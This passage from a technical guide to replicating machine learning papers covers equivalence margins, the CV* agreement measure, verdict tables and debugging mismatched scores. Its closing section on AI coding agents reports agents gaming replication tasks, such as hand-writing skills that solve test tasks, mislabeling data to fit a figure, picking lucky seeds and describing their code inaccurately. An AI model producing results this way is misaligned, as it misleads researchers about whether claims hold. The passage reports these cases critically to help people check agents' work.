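Resampling runs within each task keeps every task in every bootstrap sample. The method works with few runs per task because the tasks together supply many runs, but with only three runs per task the confidence intervals are still too narrow. The bootstrap is little help for a single task with a handful of runs.

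A replicator can apply any of the rules above to these resampled experiments. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) resamples 200,000 times to estimate how often each algorithm ranks first, second and so on. It also plots performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each score. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, no choice of average can reverse the ranking.

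These comparisons require the scores from individual runs. Older papers usually print only one average per game, so the replicator can only recompute the published summary and compare the games one by one. Even when the individual scores are available, the interquartile mean should never be reported alone, because it drops the lowest quarter of the runs. If a port fails completely on four of 26 games, the interquartile mean could exclude all of its failed runs.

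If a paper has 20 results and the replicator tests each for a significant difference at 5%, a perfect replication will fail at least one test 64% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects this. With equivalence tests, if each result has an 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. Requiring every number in the table to agree therefore nearly guarantees failure, so it is better to name one or two main results beforehand and report the share of the others that agree.

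### Degrees of agreement

Belz rejects the pass-or-fail question altogether. Her approach comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and treats the original and all reproductions as repeated measurements of one quantity. Their agreement is the coefficient of variation, adjusted for small samples:

$$CV^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ their mean, and $s^*$ their standard deviation with its small-sample bias removed. Zero means identical scores.

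Her main example is a program that grades essays by language learners. The original paper reported a score of 0.726, and four other teams produced seven more scores. The eight scores have a $CV^*$ of 3.8. For comparison, seven weighings of an ancient neck ring at the British Museum have a $CV^*$ of 2.6, although they were made up to 30 years apart and some were made before conservators cleaned off the dirt.

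A single summary number would hide that the eight essay scores fall into two groups, four at 0.680 or 0.681 and four between 0.722 and 0.732. One researcher ran the same code with the same seed and got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 in a container. The software seems to behave in two different ways, and it is useful to know which environments produce each. A replicator should plot the individual scores before computing any summary.

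$CV^*$ is least informative when there is only one original score and one reproduction, which is the case where people most want to use it. For two scores, the formula reduces almost exactly to the difference divided by the mean. In the classifier example it gives 0.79, which is the 0.6-point difference as a percentage of the mean, 76.1. Computed from error rates (23.6% and 24.2%) instead of accuracies, it is 2.5, so the same replication looks three times worse. Belz recommends at least three scores. With only two, her 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from −2.75 to 3.92, even though a standard deviation can't be negative.

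Her procedure for separating the effect of a new stack from ordinary noise is more useful than the number. The replicator first repeats the measurement under identical conditions, then chooses which conditions to vary, such as the GPU and the PyTorch version, and repeats the measurement equally often for each combination of their values. Comparing each resulting spread with the spread under identical conditions shows how much variation the changed conditions add.

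*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) extended the approach beyond single scores. As *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes it, the method compares sets of scores by correlation, labels by agreement between raters, and findings by the proportion that the replication confirms. Correlation ignores uniform shifts, so a replication that scores 5 points lower everywhere gets a perfect 1. The method counts each pairwise ranking of systems as a finding. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and guessing confirms half of them on average, so a rate of 60% is poor.

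*RecourseBench* (2026), a test suite for methods that tell people how to change an automated decision about them, uses $CV^*$ and separately checks each paper's claims. Using both makes sense because $CV^*$ alone can't show whether a claim still holds. A value of 0.79 is excellent for a claimed gain of 10 points but too large for a claimed gain of half a point. Belz objects to comparing conclusions because people often disagree about whether two results support the same one, which is a good reason to fix the criterion in advance.

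### Choosing the margin

Choosing the margin takes judgment, because no formula can supply it. *baymedr*, a paper on software for clinical trials, says that setting the margin is not a statistical question and leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. Medicine has some well-grounded margins. For example, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that a difference of about 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale makes patients with lower back pain feel "slightly better." Deep learning has no comparable convention, so the replicator has to base the margin on the claim being tested and the purpose of the replication.

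| Basis | Margin in the example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the published gain | 0.6 points | Checking a paper that claims an improvement |
| The smallest loss that would change a decision | Depends on the user | Deciding whether to adopt the method |
| What the budget can confirm | About 0.6 points with five runs on each side | When nothing else is available |
| What the original could detect a third of the time | 0.33 points | Judging a gap close to zero |

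The 1-point margin used so far is generous, since a score of 75.4 would pass despite being only 0.2 above the published baseline. That may suit someone who needs a classifier with roughly 76% accuracy, but a replicator checking the claimed gain of 1.2 points should use a margin of 0.6. The example then fails on its absolute score, although the ranking and the gap still hold.

As a fallback, Lakens proposes setting the margin according to the budget. Researchers who can afford only a few runs get a very wide margin, and stating it is honest about how little they can rule out. Oddly, though, a smaller budget then leads to a more lenient standard. The margin should at least never exceed the gain the paper claims.

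Margins in accuracy points are better than margins in standard deviations, which psychologists often use. Two standard deviations is 0.6 points for the first pair of experiments and 3 points for the noisy pair, so noise would again make it easier for a replication to count as successful.

Readers may want a different margin from the replicator's, so the report can give the smallest margin at which the replication would pass. This is the outer end of the 90% interval, 0.93 points in the example.

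### Writing the verdict

"Reproduced" or "not reproduced" is too coarse for a case like this one, in which the score dropped and the claim held. Heyard and colleagues describe a project whose team used four categories: fully reproduced, not fully reproduced but with the same conclusion, not reproduced and with a different conclusion, and not reproduced because information was missing. A form with a separate line for each kind of claim is clearer, because a reader can see which one failed. For the invented classifier, with the margins set beforehand, it would look like this:

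| Part | Evidence | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 75.8 against 76.4, difference 0.6 (90% interval 0.3 to 0.9) | Interval within 1 point | Confirmed, with a small real drop |
| Ranking | New method leads by 1.1 (95% interval 0.7 to 1.5) | Interval above zero | Confirmed |
| Size of the gap | 1.1 against 1.2 (90% interval for the difference −0.3 to 0.5) | Interval within 0.6 points | Confirmed |
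| Explanation | No experiment run | None | Not tested |

The same few words should mean the same thing in every report, whether a person or an AI agent fills it in:

| Verdict | For a score | For a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The interval lies entirely inside the margin | The interval lies entirely above zero |
| Contradicted | The interval lies entirely outside the margin | The baseline wins clearly, or the gap is near zero and significantly below the small-telescopes threshold |
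| Inconclusive | The interval crosses an edge of the margin | Anything else |

An inconclusive verdict is a finding about the experiment, and the replicator should report what would resolve it. More runs are sometimes enough, but in the noisy pair they can't resolve the comparison of absolute scores. The original's three runs alone leave an uncertainty of about 1.4 points either way, so no number of new runs can show agreement within 1 point. The replicator can still settle the ranking by training both methods on the new stack, or rerun the original code on the original stack if it still works.

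A replication should judge a paper's explanation separately from its scores, because matching the scores is not evidence for the explanation. If the paper says that its new training method works by making the classifier less dependent on image texture, the replicator could reproduce every number in the results table without learning whether that is true. Testing it requires another experiment, such as training classifiers with and without the method on images with the texture smoothed away and checking whether the gap between their scores shrinks.

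## Finding the cause when the numbers do not match

A gap is worth investigating only if it exceeds the margin and remains after running a few more seeds. The student team in the study by Jiang and colleagues counted a rebuilt vision model as finished once it came within 1% to 3% of the paper's score. That margin is too loose for checking a published gain of half a point. Finding the cause of a real gap can take months, because almost any mistake lowers the final score and the score doesn't show which mistake it was. It helps to start with tests that take minutes and rule out whole parts of the program.

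### The order of the tests

| Test | Cost for a small image network | If the test fails, check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the authors' released weights | Minutes | Test data, preprocessing, metric, network definition |
| Compare the early loss curve with the authors' log or with the old code | Minutes to an hour | Depends on where the curves separate |
| Train on a single batch until the network memorizes it | Minutes | Loss function, gradients, optimizer |
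| Swap one difference at a time between the old and new setups | Several full runs per swap | The swapped part |

If the released weights reach the published score in the new setup, the evaluation works and the fault is in training. Ravi and colleagues used this test on TRUNK, a tree of small networks that sorts images into finer and finer groups. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the released weights scored 85.77%, as in the paper, but retraining with the authors' scripts gave only 63.62%. The scripts trained a ready-made tree and lacked the code that builds one. After the team wrote that code, retraining reached 84.30%.

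The new code probably differed from the original, though. On SVHN, a dataset of house number images, it lowered accuracy from 98.22% to 90.24%, while the published accuracy was 96.75%.

This test can't detect faults in components used only during training, such as dropout or the optimizer. Weights that the authors trained on leaked test images will also pass.

*Early loss curves.* An untrained classifier with $K$ categories should start with a loss of about $\ln K$, which is 4.6 for CIFAR-100. A much higher value suggests that the starting weights or the inputs have the wrong scale. After that, the way the new curve differs from the old one gives a clue:

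- If the curves agree for 60 epochs and then separate, the learning-rate schedule is the likely cause.
- If the training loss matches but test accuracy is lower, the test preprocessing or the stored batch-normalization averages may be wrong.
- If training loss and test accuracy are both lower, the network is overfitting, perhaps because weight decay or random image changes are missing.
- If the training loss is higher from the start, the learning rate may be wrong, or part of the network may not be learning.

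The replicator switches off dropout, weight decay and random image changes, then trains on a single batch of 128 images several hundred times. The loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the fault is in the small amount of code that this test runs. A low loss doesn't rule out a fault, because a network can also memorize images with the wrong labels. It also helps to take one optimizer step and check that every weight array has changed.

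*Swapping parts.* If the old setup still runs somewhere, the replicator can change the code, the library version and the GPU separately, as in the V100 project. It is best to do this starting from each setup. Changing one part of the old setup shows whether that change alone can cause the gap, and restoring one part of the new setup shows whether that alone removes it. If the two tests point to different parts, the gap comes from a combination of changes. With three parts, the old and new setups and the six single swaps cover all eight possible combinations of old and new parts.

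The same approach works inside a library. In *Debugging story*, a PyTorch developer's model produced garbage text after `torch.compile`, which translates a model into faster code in several stages. The text was correct when the last stage, Inductor, was switched off, so the fault was in Inductor. The developer then tried PyTorch's tool for shrinking a failing model to its faulty operation, but it crashed on this model, which had thousands of operations.

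### Searching by halves

If the unedited code gets the right score on an old PyTorch version and the wrong one on a new version, testing the version in the middle rules out half of the range. Repeating this takes about $\log_2 n$ tests for $n$ candidates. PyTorch had 30 releases from 1.0 to 2.15, not counting bug-fix releases, so the score could have changed at any of 29 steps, and five tests are enough to find which one. Searching the 3,117 commits in version 2.15 would take twelve more tests, usually with a new build of PyTorch each time. JAX's *Investigating a regression* saves some of that work by first testing the ready-made containers that NVIDIA publishes every night.

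`git bisect` uses binary search to find the commit that changed the result. It picks the middle commit, the user or a script marks it good or bad, and the command picks the next one to test. This helps when a paper's code worked at the time of submission but a later commit broke it. It also works on the replicator's own edits if each one is a separate commit, and six tests are enough for 40 edits.

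The method assumes that every version before the change is good and every later one is bad. If two releases each lower the score by half a point, the search finds only one of them, so the replicator should check that undoing that change closes the whole gap. The guide for IREE, a machine learning compiler, advises keeping the range of versions small because the test itself may break partway through the search, as it could here when the Python version has to change.

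Testing the middle version first is not always best. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *BISCEPTER*, collected 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that half of the bugs came from the newest 0.69% of the commits. Choosing test points by this pattern, instead of halving the range each time, reduced the number of tests by about 26%. But those reports mostly come from people who upgrade often. Someone who moves from 2019 software to 2026 software has no reason to expect that a recent change is the cause, and does better to start with versions whose release notes mention a function that the code uses.

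### How many runs a noisy search needs

A training run is an unreliable test because a good version can fail with an unlucky seed. *Time Travel* (2025) points out that bisection is not guaranteed to end in the right place when test results are inconsistent. After one wrong result, every later test is in the wrong half of the versions.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes the simplest remedy, which is to repeat each test until its chance of error is the acceptable risk for the whole search divided by the number of tests. For a total risk of 5%, each of five tests may be wrong 1% of the time. Suppose the replicator trains $k$ seeds on a version and calls it good if their average is closer to the good score than to the bad one. The average then misleads only if it is off by more than half the gap $g$, so the number of seeds is

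$$k = \frac{4z^2\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

where $z$ is 2.33 for five tests and 2.64 for twelve. With a run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.4 points:

| Gap to trace | 30 releases (5 tests) | 3,117 commits (12 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 seed each, 5 runs | 2 seeds each, 24 runs |
| 1 point | 4 seeds each, 20 runs | 5 seeds each, 60 runs |
| 0.5 points | 14 seeds each, 70 runs | 18 seeds each, 216 runs |

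These counts exclude the runs needed to establish the good and bad scores. At 3 GPU-hours a run, tracing a half-point difference through the releases would take 210 GPU-hours, five times as many as the 14 planned runs of the pooling-layer replication.

A search that adapts to its results needs fewer runs. The replicator keeps a probability for each possible change point, runs the next seed at the version that splits the total probability in half, and updates the probabilities with the result. A later result can correct an earlier mistake. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound which implies that any method needs at least about nine runs on average to trace a one-point gap through the releases, compared with 20 in the table.

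The search takes even less compute if the replicator compares early results instead of final scores. If the first and last versions in the range give different outputs for one saved batch, or different weights after ten deterministic steps, the replicator can look for the version that introduced the difference with one short run per version. A few full runs are then needed to confirm that this difference also causes the gap in the score, because many harmless changes alter the last digits of these values.

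### A frozen layer on an Apple GPU

In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Elana Simon (2025) describes trying to find out why the loss stopped falling too early when she trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a two-layer network whose encoder turns its input into a few active features and whose decoder rebuilds the input from them. Months before, the same design had reached much lower losses on similar data, but she could not restore the old environment, so she had no working version to compare with.

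She spent days on learning rates, schedules and layer sizes, and nothing helped. Then she looked at the weights and found that the encoder's had not changed at all since the start of training, while the decoder's had. After that, each test ruled something out:

| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the encoder's gradients | Present and large | The loss and the backward pass work |
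| Replace Adam with plain gradient descent | The encoder learns | The fault is in Adam |
| Look at Adam's two running averages | The average of squared gradients is exactly zero | Adam is not storing that average |
| Switch to 64-bit numbers | The encoder learns | Looks like a rounding problem |
| Use 32-bit numbers on the CPU | The encoder learns | Rounding is not the cause, the Apple GPU code is |
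| Store the encoder's weights in the usual memory order | The encoder learns | The GPU code fails for one memory layout |

The fourth test misled her because she had also moved the program to the CPU, since Apple GPUs do not support 64-bit numbers in PyTorch. An AI model she consulted gave an explanation involving overflow, but she could not find any overflow in the code.

The encoder had the unusual layout because the program had created its weights by transposing the decoder's. For such arrays, PyTorch made a temporary copy in the normal order, computed on that, and was supposed to copy the result back. Two of the operations in Adam did not copy it back. If only the first had failed, Adam would have divided by almost zero and the weights would have exploded, which would have been easy to notice. Because the second failed too, the weights did not change.

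Testing on a single batch might well have missed this fault, since the decoder alone can probably memorize a small batch. Checking that every weight array changes after one step would have found it.

Simon was using PyTorch 2.2.1, and version 2.4 had already fixed both operations. Other packages in her project prevented an upgrade, but a short script with one layer and one optimizer step needs none of them. Once she knew the symptom, she could have tested the newest PyTorch in a separate installation within minutes. She also found the same fault in PyTorch's random-number functions, where it was still unfixed in the latest release at the time on older versions of macOS.

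### Eight months on human preferences

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play games from human judgments about which of two short clips was better. Matthew Rahtz tried to write his own version as a side project, which he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He expected it to take three months, but it took about eight. Getting his code to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

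The project used 442 GPU-hours and thousands of CPU-hours, and cost about $850 in cloud computing.

Rahtz's worst bug set him back a couple of months. His program used the game images to train both the player and the network that predicts human preferences, but he had forgotten to rescale them for the preference network. He had also made a mistake in rescaling the predicted rewards. The preference network's accuracy looked fine, so it gave no sign of a problem. Then, in an unrelated change, he gave the network the difference between successive frames, and this worked far better than it should have. He eventually realized that subtraction removes the constant background, which pointed to the scaling.

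Rahtz also found that dropout was switching off different neurons for each of the two clips that the preference network processes with the same weights. When he made it switch off the same neurons for both clips, training stopped working, although the network's accuracy was unchanged. He does not explain why. A replicator should therefore not assume that fixing a mistake will raise the score.

Near the end, he reran a setup that had worked before, and it succeeded only once in three tries. Such variation makes it nearly impossible to diagnose a problem from single runs. If a correct program succeeds a third of the time, three runs will all fail 30% of the time, and it takes eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Someone who judges each fix by one run will discard the right fix two times out of three.

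Rahtz's main change was to run fewer experiments and think more. Trying the first idea is efficient when a test takes seconds, but some of his runs took ten hours. He began to list every possible cause and how likely it was, and sometimes spent several days without starting a run. He logged the question each run was meant to answer. Before each run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed, and fixed whatever problems came to mind until the answer was "very surprised".

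### What each cause predicts

Once several tests are done, the pattern of results is more informative than any one of them:

| Cause | Authors' code on the original versions | New setup | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the port | Reaches the published score | Falls short, even with the same GPU | Feed both programs one saved batch and find the first difference |
| Changed stack | Reaches the published score | The authors' unedited code also falls short | Restore one library, setting or GPU and see whether the score returns |
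| Unsuitable hyperparameters | Reaches the published score | Falls short, although every one-batch comparison passes | Retune the method and its baseline equally |
| Missing training detail | Falls short, although the released weights score well | Falls short by about as much | Find the detail, or ask the authors |
| Lucky original | The average falls short, but the best runs come close | Same average | Run more seeds |
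| Wrong original | Reaches the published score, but only with the authors' flawed analysis | Same | Correct the analysis and score the same runs again |

The second column is the most useful because it separates causes in the replicator's work from causes in the paper. When the old software versions no longer run on any available GPU, the causes in the first three rows become hard to tell apart, and an inflated original result can look like any of them. The baseline's score then helps, because a changed stack usually lowers the scores of both methods, while a lucky original result affects only the method the paper promotes.

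A gap can also have more than one cause. If the published score was 0.4 points too high by luck and the new software and hardware lower the score by 0.3 points, the gap will be 0.7 points, and no single test will explain all of it. The replicator should add up what each test explains and report the rest as unexplained.

A few incorrect published results fit none of the rows, for example when an author copied a number from the wrong experiment. No run of the authors' code will then reach the published score, and this failure looks the same as one caused by a detail missing from the paper unless the authors released the weights or a log.

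### When to stop

A replicator has good reason to stop looking for the cause when the remaining gap is smaller than the margin, when the planned budget has run out, or when the remaining explanations all predict the same result for every test the replicator can run. A new idea is a reason to continue only if some test could show it to be wrong.

Ravi's team stopped well short of the published 91.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, for which the authors had left no training recipe. Their first attempt reached 67.61%, and the best of their later recipes reached 81.53%. Repeating that recipe with the same seed on another A100 gave 79.72%, so further changes worth a point or two would have been hard to distinguish from noise. The released weights do score 91.99%, so the network can reach that accuracy. The failure therefore suggests that the published training instructions are incomplete, and it provides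 little evidence about whether the method works.

Without released weights, an unexplained failure counts against the paper only as far as the replicator has excluded other causes. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true. Sound claims fail perhaps a third of the time when someone reimplements them, which is close to Raff's overall failure rate, and false ones fail perhaps 95% of the time. After one failed reimplementation, the reader should still be about 58% sure:

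$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.33}{0.8 \times 0.33 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.58$$

If the replicator instead ran the authors' code on the original versions with many seeds, and the baseline matched its published score, a sound claim might fail only 5% of the time. The same calculation then gives 17%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why finding the cause matters more than the size of the gap.

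A report of such a failure should give the setup, the number of seeds, the hours spent and the causes that the tests excluded. "We could not reach the published score in 60 GPU-hours with the authors' settings on PyTorch 2.15, and we could not test the original versions" is a fair statement, but "the result does not reproduce" would overstate the finding. The score can be marked "contradicted" on the new stack even if the cause is unknown. If the replicator has narrowed the mismatch to a short script, as Simon did, publishing the script lets the authors or the library's developers check the fault without repeating the search.

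## Using AI agents to reproduce and audit papers

Much of the work of replication is slow but routine, such as installing old software versions until a script starts, searching commits for a setting, or comparing two programs layer by layer. Coding agents can now do a good deal of it. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. It sees the output of each command before issuing the next, and continues until it reports that the job is finished or runs out of time.

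One person can run dozens of agents at once, so the bottleneck becomes checking their work. An agent can reach the published score without testing the paper's claims, and its final report may look the same as one from a sound replication.

### Benchmarks for reruns and reimplementations

Tests of these agents differ mainly in how much of the original work the agent gets. In CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton, the agent receives a paper's code and data and must answer questions about the output, so the benchmark tests whether it can rerun existing code. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* announced the benchmark in 2024, when the best agent got 21% of the hardest tasks right. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the researchers' own agent program and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers then checked the failures by hand, found that most were mistakes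 by the automatic grader, raised the score to 95%, and declared the benchmark solved.

PaperBench gives the agent only the paper. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, in *PaperBench*, chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and asked agents to write all the code and run the experiments. Each paper has a rubric, a tree of more and more specific requirements that the paper's authors helped to write. A judge, which is another language model, marks the smallest requirements as passed or failed, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it. A very small rubric for the invented pooling layer might look like this:

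| Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the layer and both networks correctly | 3 | 1 |
| All 14 training runs finish | 1 | 1 |
| The new layer beats ordinary pooling | 2 | 0 |

The agent gets $(3+1+0)/6$, or 67%, although it didn't reproduce the claim. If the layer has no effect, an honest agent can't score higher than that. A rubric score therefore measures how much of the expected work an agent did, not whether the paper is correct.

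In 2025 the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench. Machine learning PhDs scored 41.4%, but they attempted only three of the benchmark's 20 papers, so their score should be compared with the 26.6% that OpenAI's o1 model got on those three, although people often compare it with the 21%. Models have gone through several generations since then, so neither comparison describes today's agents.

### Replica and Faraday

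In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) introduce Replica, the newest benchmark of this kind, and also try to train an agent that replicates papers better. Replica has 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers from 1990 to 2026. For each task, a language model removed one results figure from a copy of the paper. The agent gets that copy, internet access, one hour and a seventh of an H200 GPU. Few modern experiments fit within those limits, so the agent has to design the most faithful small version that does.

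Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would cover the paper's claim and not details such as the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, has the figure and ten minutes to look through the agent's code and full log. It scores each of five things from 0 to 1: resemblance to the original figure, support for the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of the compute budget, and honesty.

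The team then used these scores to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs GPT-5.5 to write the code. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of 68 new tasks from other sciences. Since the same judge provided the training scores and graded the results, some of the lead may come from Faraday learning to suit that judge. To check this, the team asked human experts to review 41 cases in which the judge put Faraday well ahead. The experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, against about 14 expected by chance. That supports the judge's grading in clear cases, but as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

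Every agent did worse on newer papers. This is encouraging for someone reproducing a paper from 2005, though the reasons are mundane. The models' training data includes more about famous old papers, and old experiments are small enough to finish in an hour. The agents also wrote new code for a current stack, so they never had to deal with old libraries.

### Agents as auditors

An agent can also look for problems without trying to reproduce the results, as AuditOwl did with the NeurIPS papers. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,149 recent papers, using complaints people posted as GitHub issues when they couldn't reproduce a result. Four agents read each paper and its repository without running the code. The best, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program, found at least one problem related to a user's complaint for about 90% of the papers.

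The criterion is lenient, because one match per paper is enough and the match only has to concern the same issue. The agents were less good at finding the exact place in the code. An agent that lists twenty suspicions will also match more often than one that lists three. Still, spending half an hour on such a list before a long training run is probably worthwhile, because the problems that stop other users are likely to stop the replicator too.

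### Two exercises on ICML 2026

In July 2026, two groups ran agents on papers from ICML 2026. The papers were only months old, so changes in software and hardware explain few of the failures.

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, held an open competition from 15 July to 2 August. Participants picked a paper, had their own agent try to reproduce it and published a logbook with a page for each claim. An automated judge gave each claim a verdict. Under the rules of Hugging Face (2026), a full reproduction or a full refutation earned two points, a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale earned one, and anything else earned none.

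The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The outcomes overlap:

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,140 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

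The total of 35,908 claims would mean 16 per paper. The leading entrants' logbooks covered between five and six claims each, so the total may count a claim once for every logbook in which it was tested.

The competition found real faults, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between paper and code, and a score that padding tokens had distorted. Reviewers later disproved some of the competition's refutations. Many claims stayed undecided because files were missing or the runs were too small. The 12% is therefore a lower bound on the share of papers that reproduce, and the true share is probably well above it.

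Limited compute was one reason the runs were small. Hugging Face offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants, $15,000 in all. To save money, entrants could also replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full points, provided the model wasn't the paper's own contribution. Such a substitution is a fair test of whether a method works in general, but it can't confirm a published number.

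The second exercise came from SAI, a company that Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, SAI's system reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. It downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper claim by claim. SAI counted 105 completed reproductions, although only 104 of the papers had public code, and the article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

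SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of the 105 papers, and more than 80% in eight. The median was 28% to 30%. It rose to between 42% and 50% after SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Much of the shortfall therefore came from untested claims, which Huxiu counted as failures when it reported that over nine in ten of these papers failed verification.

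The remaining failures, which are harder to excuse, included code that didn't run, missing files and instructions, broken dependencies, and output that disagreed with the paper. One paper's selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released checkpoint. Another included a table of ratings from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code. Four papers relied on hosted models that went offline within a few months of publication, which is a form of environment drift.

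SAI also estimated what a complete rerun of each paper would cost at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, 17 papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face's $15,000 of starting credit would not have paid for two reruns at the median cost.

### What a logbook can hide

The logbooks from the competition vary widely. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covered a paper about training models against a deception detector. The experiment gave five math problems to a small commercial model, which solved two. The entrant correctly marked three of the five claims inconclusive because testing them required training. The entrant labeled the other two "toy", one of them because correct answers were longer than wrong ones. Neither result is relevant to deception detectors.

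*Falsification logbook* declares all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning false without running a model, by redoing the arithmetic on the paper's own tables. For example, one claimed drop of 39.7% is actually a drop of 39.7 percentage points, or 60%. This check is useful and takes little compute, so any replicator should do it before training. But it corrects the wording of a claim and doesn't show whether the experiment reproduces. In the competition, it could still earn as many points as a full set of training runs.

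A user commenting on a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, rebuilt the ranking from the competition's public files. The leader had submitted 363 judged logbooks in 19 days, about 19 a day, which leaves a person little time to read what the agent did.

The same recount found 405 cases, across 240 papers, in which one logbook had verified a claim and another had falsified it. In one case, the claim was that a mathematical statement holds for parameter values up to and including 2/3. The first agent tested exactly 2/3 and found that the statement fails there. The second tested four values up to 0.5, saw a mismatch at 0.66 and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge, which was GLM-5.2 throughout, accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its own conclusion, so its verdicts on logbooks are only indirect evidence about the papers.

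### Reaching the number without the experiment

An agent whose task is to match a figure has an easy way out when training fails, which is to produce the figure some other way. Falck's team read through the runs in which Faraday led its rivals by the most and found several such shortcuts:

- A 2002 paper trained small recurrent networks to produce a regular rectangular wave. When training failed, GPT-5.5 pushed the network toward the wave through its starting weights and extra loss terms, then chose a checkpoint that looked right.
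- Voyager is an agent that learns skills while it explores a game, and the figure tests whether those skills carry over to new tasks. Claude wrote the skill library by hand, including skills that solve the test tasks.
- A materials paper tests a model at high temperature after fine-tuning it at low temperature. GPT-5.5 drew both datasets from one generator that had no temperature setting, and labeled the axis as if it had.

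Each run produced a plausible plot, so all three would have passed a check of the plot alone. The developers of a rival agent picked these cases, so the cases illustrate the shortcuts but don't show how common they are.

Agents also often describe their own work wrongly. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an automated judge found an integrity failure in 450 of its 540 judgments of papers that AI research agents had written. Descriptions didn't match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and the judge couldn't trace numbers to their source in 38%. Selective reporting was rare, at 5%. The rate of mismatches between text and code varied by model, with 0% for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 56% to 84% for six of the nine agents.

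An agent can also mislead without breaking any rule. In the pooling-layer example, suppose the runs average 78.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. About one seed in six reaches the published 79.2%, so an agent that tries ten seeds has an 82% chance of finding one that does. If it was told to "reproduce 79.2%", it could stop there and appear to have succeeded.

### How far to trust the judge

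Automated judges make two sorts of error, and repeating the judgment helps with only one. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has GPT-6 Astra judge every submission four times and passes a requirement only if at least three judgments agree that it is met. Suppose each judgment is wrong 10% of the time, at random. The rule then passes an unmet requirement with probability

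$$4(0.1)^3(0.9) + (0.1)^4 \approx 0.4\%$$

and fails one that the agent has met about 5% of the time. The rule is strict on purpose. But if the judge misreads the same line of code each time, four judgments are no better than one.

The Replica study measured both sides of this. It compared how two graders ranked the same attempts, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, two graders agree on the order of a random pair of attempts with probability $(1+\tau)/2$:

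| Graders | $\tau$ | Agreement on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with task-specific rubric, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| That judge and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge with one general prompt and a human expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The team chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. Even so, the judge's repeated judgments match each other far more closely than they match the experts', and the experts hardly agree among themselves. A single judge's ranking of two similar replications is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

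The agent also needs checking, and it is best tested on papers whose results people have already confirmed. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 social science papers, for which agents had to write new analysis code. With the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated effects had the right sign and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Because up to 30% fell outside the intervals even though the papers were sound, the same miss rate from these agents on untested papers would not be evidence against those papers. The program around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.4 did better in OpenCode than in OpenAI's own program.

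### Setting up an agent for one paper

For the pooling layer, the engineer can delegate most of the work to an AI agent and keep control of the few decisions that determine what the result means.

*Withholding the target.* The agent gets the code and the plan, but not the target score of 79.2%. Replica removes the figure and hides the rubric. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) describes a system that splits the work among several agents and shows the grading criteria only to the judge. This isn't enough for a famous paper, because the model may have seen the score in training or may look it up online. The engineer can add a run that has no published result, such as the same comparison on another dataset. Falck's team built 20 such variants by changing the dataset or the claim.

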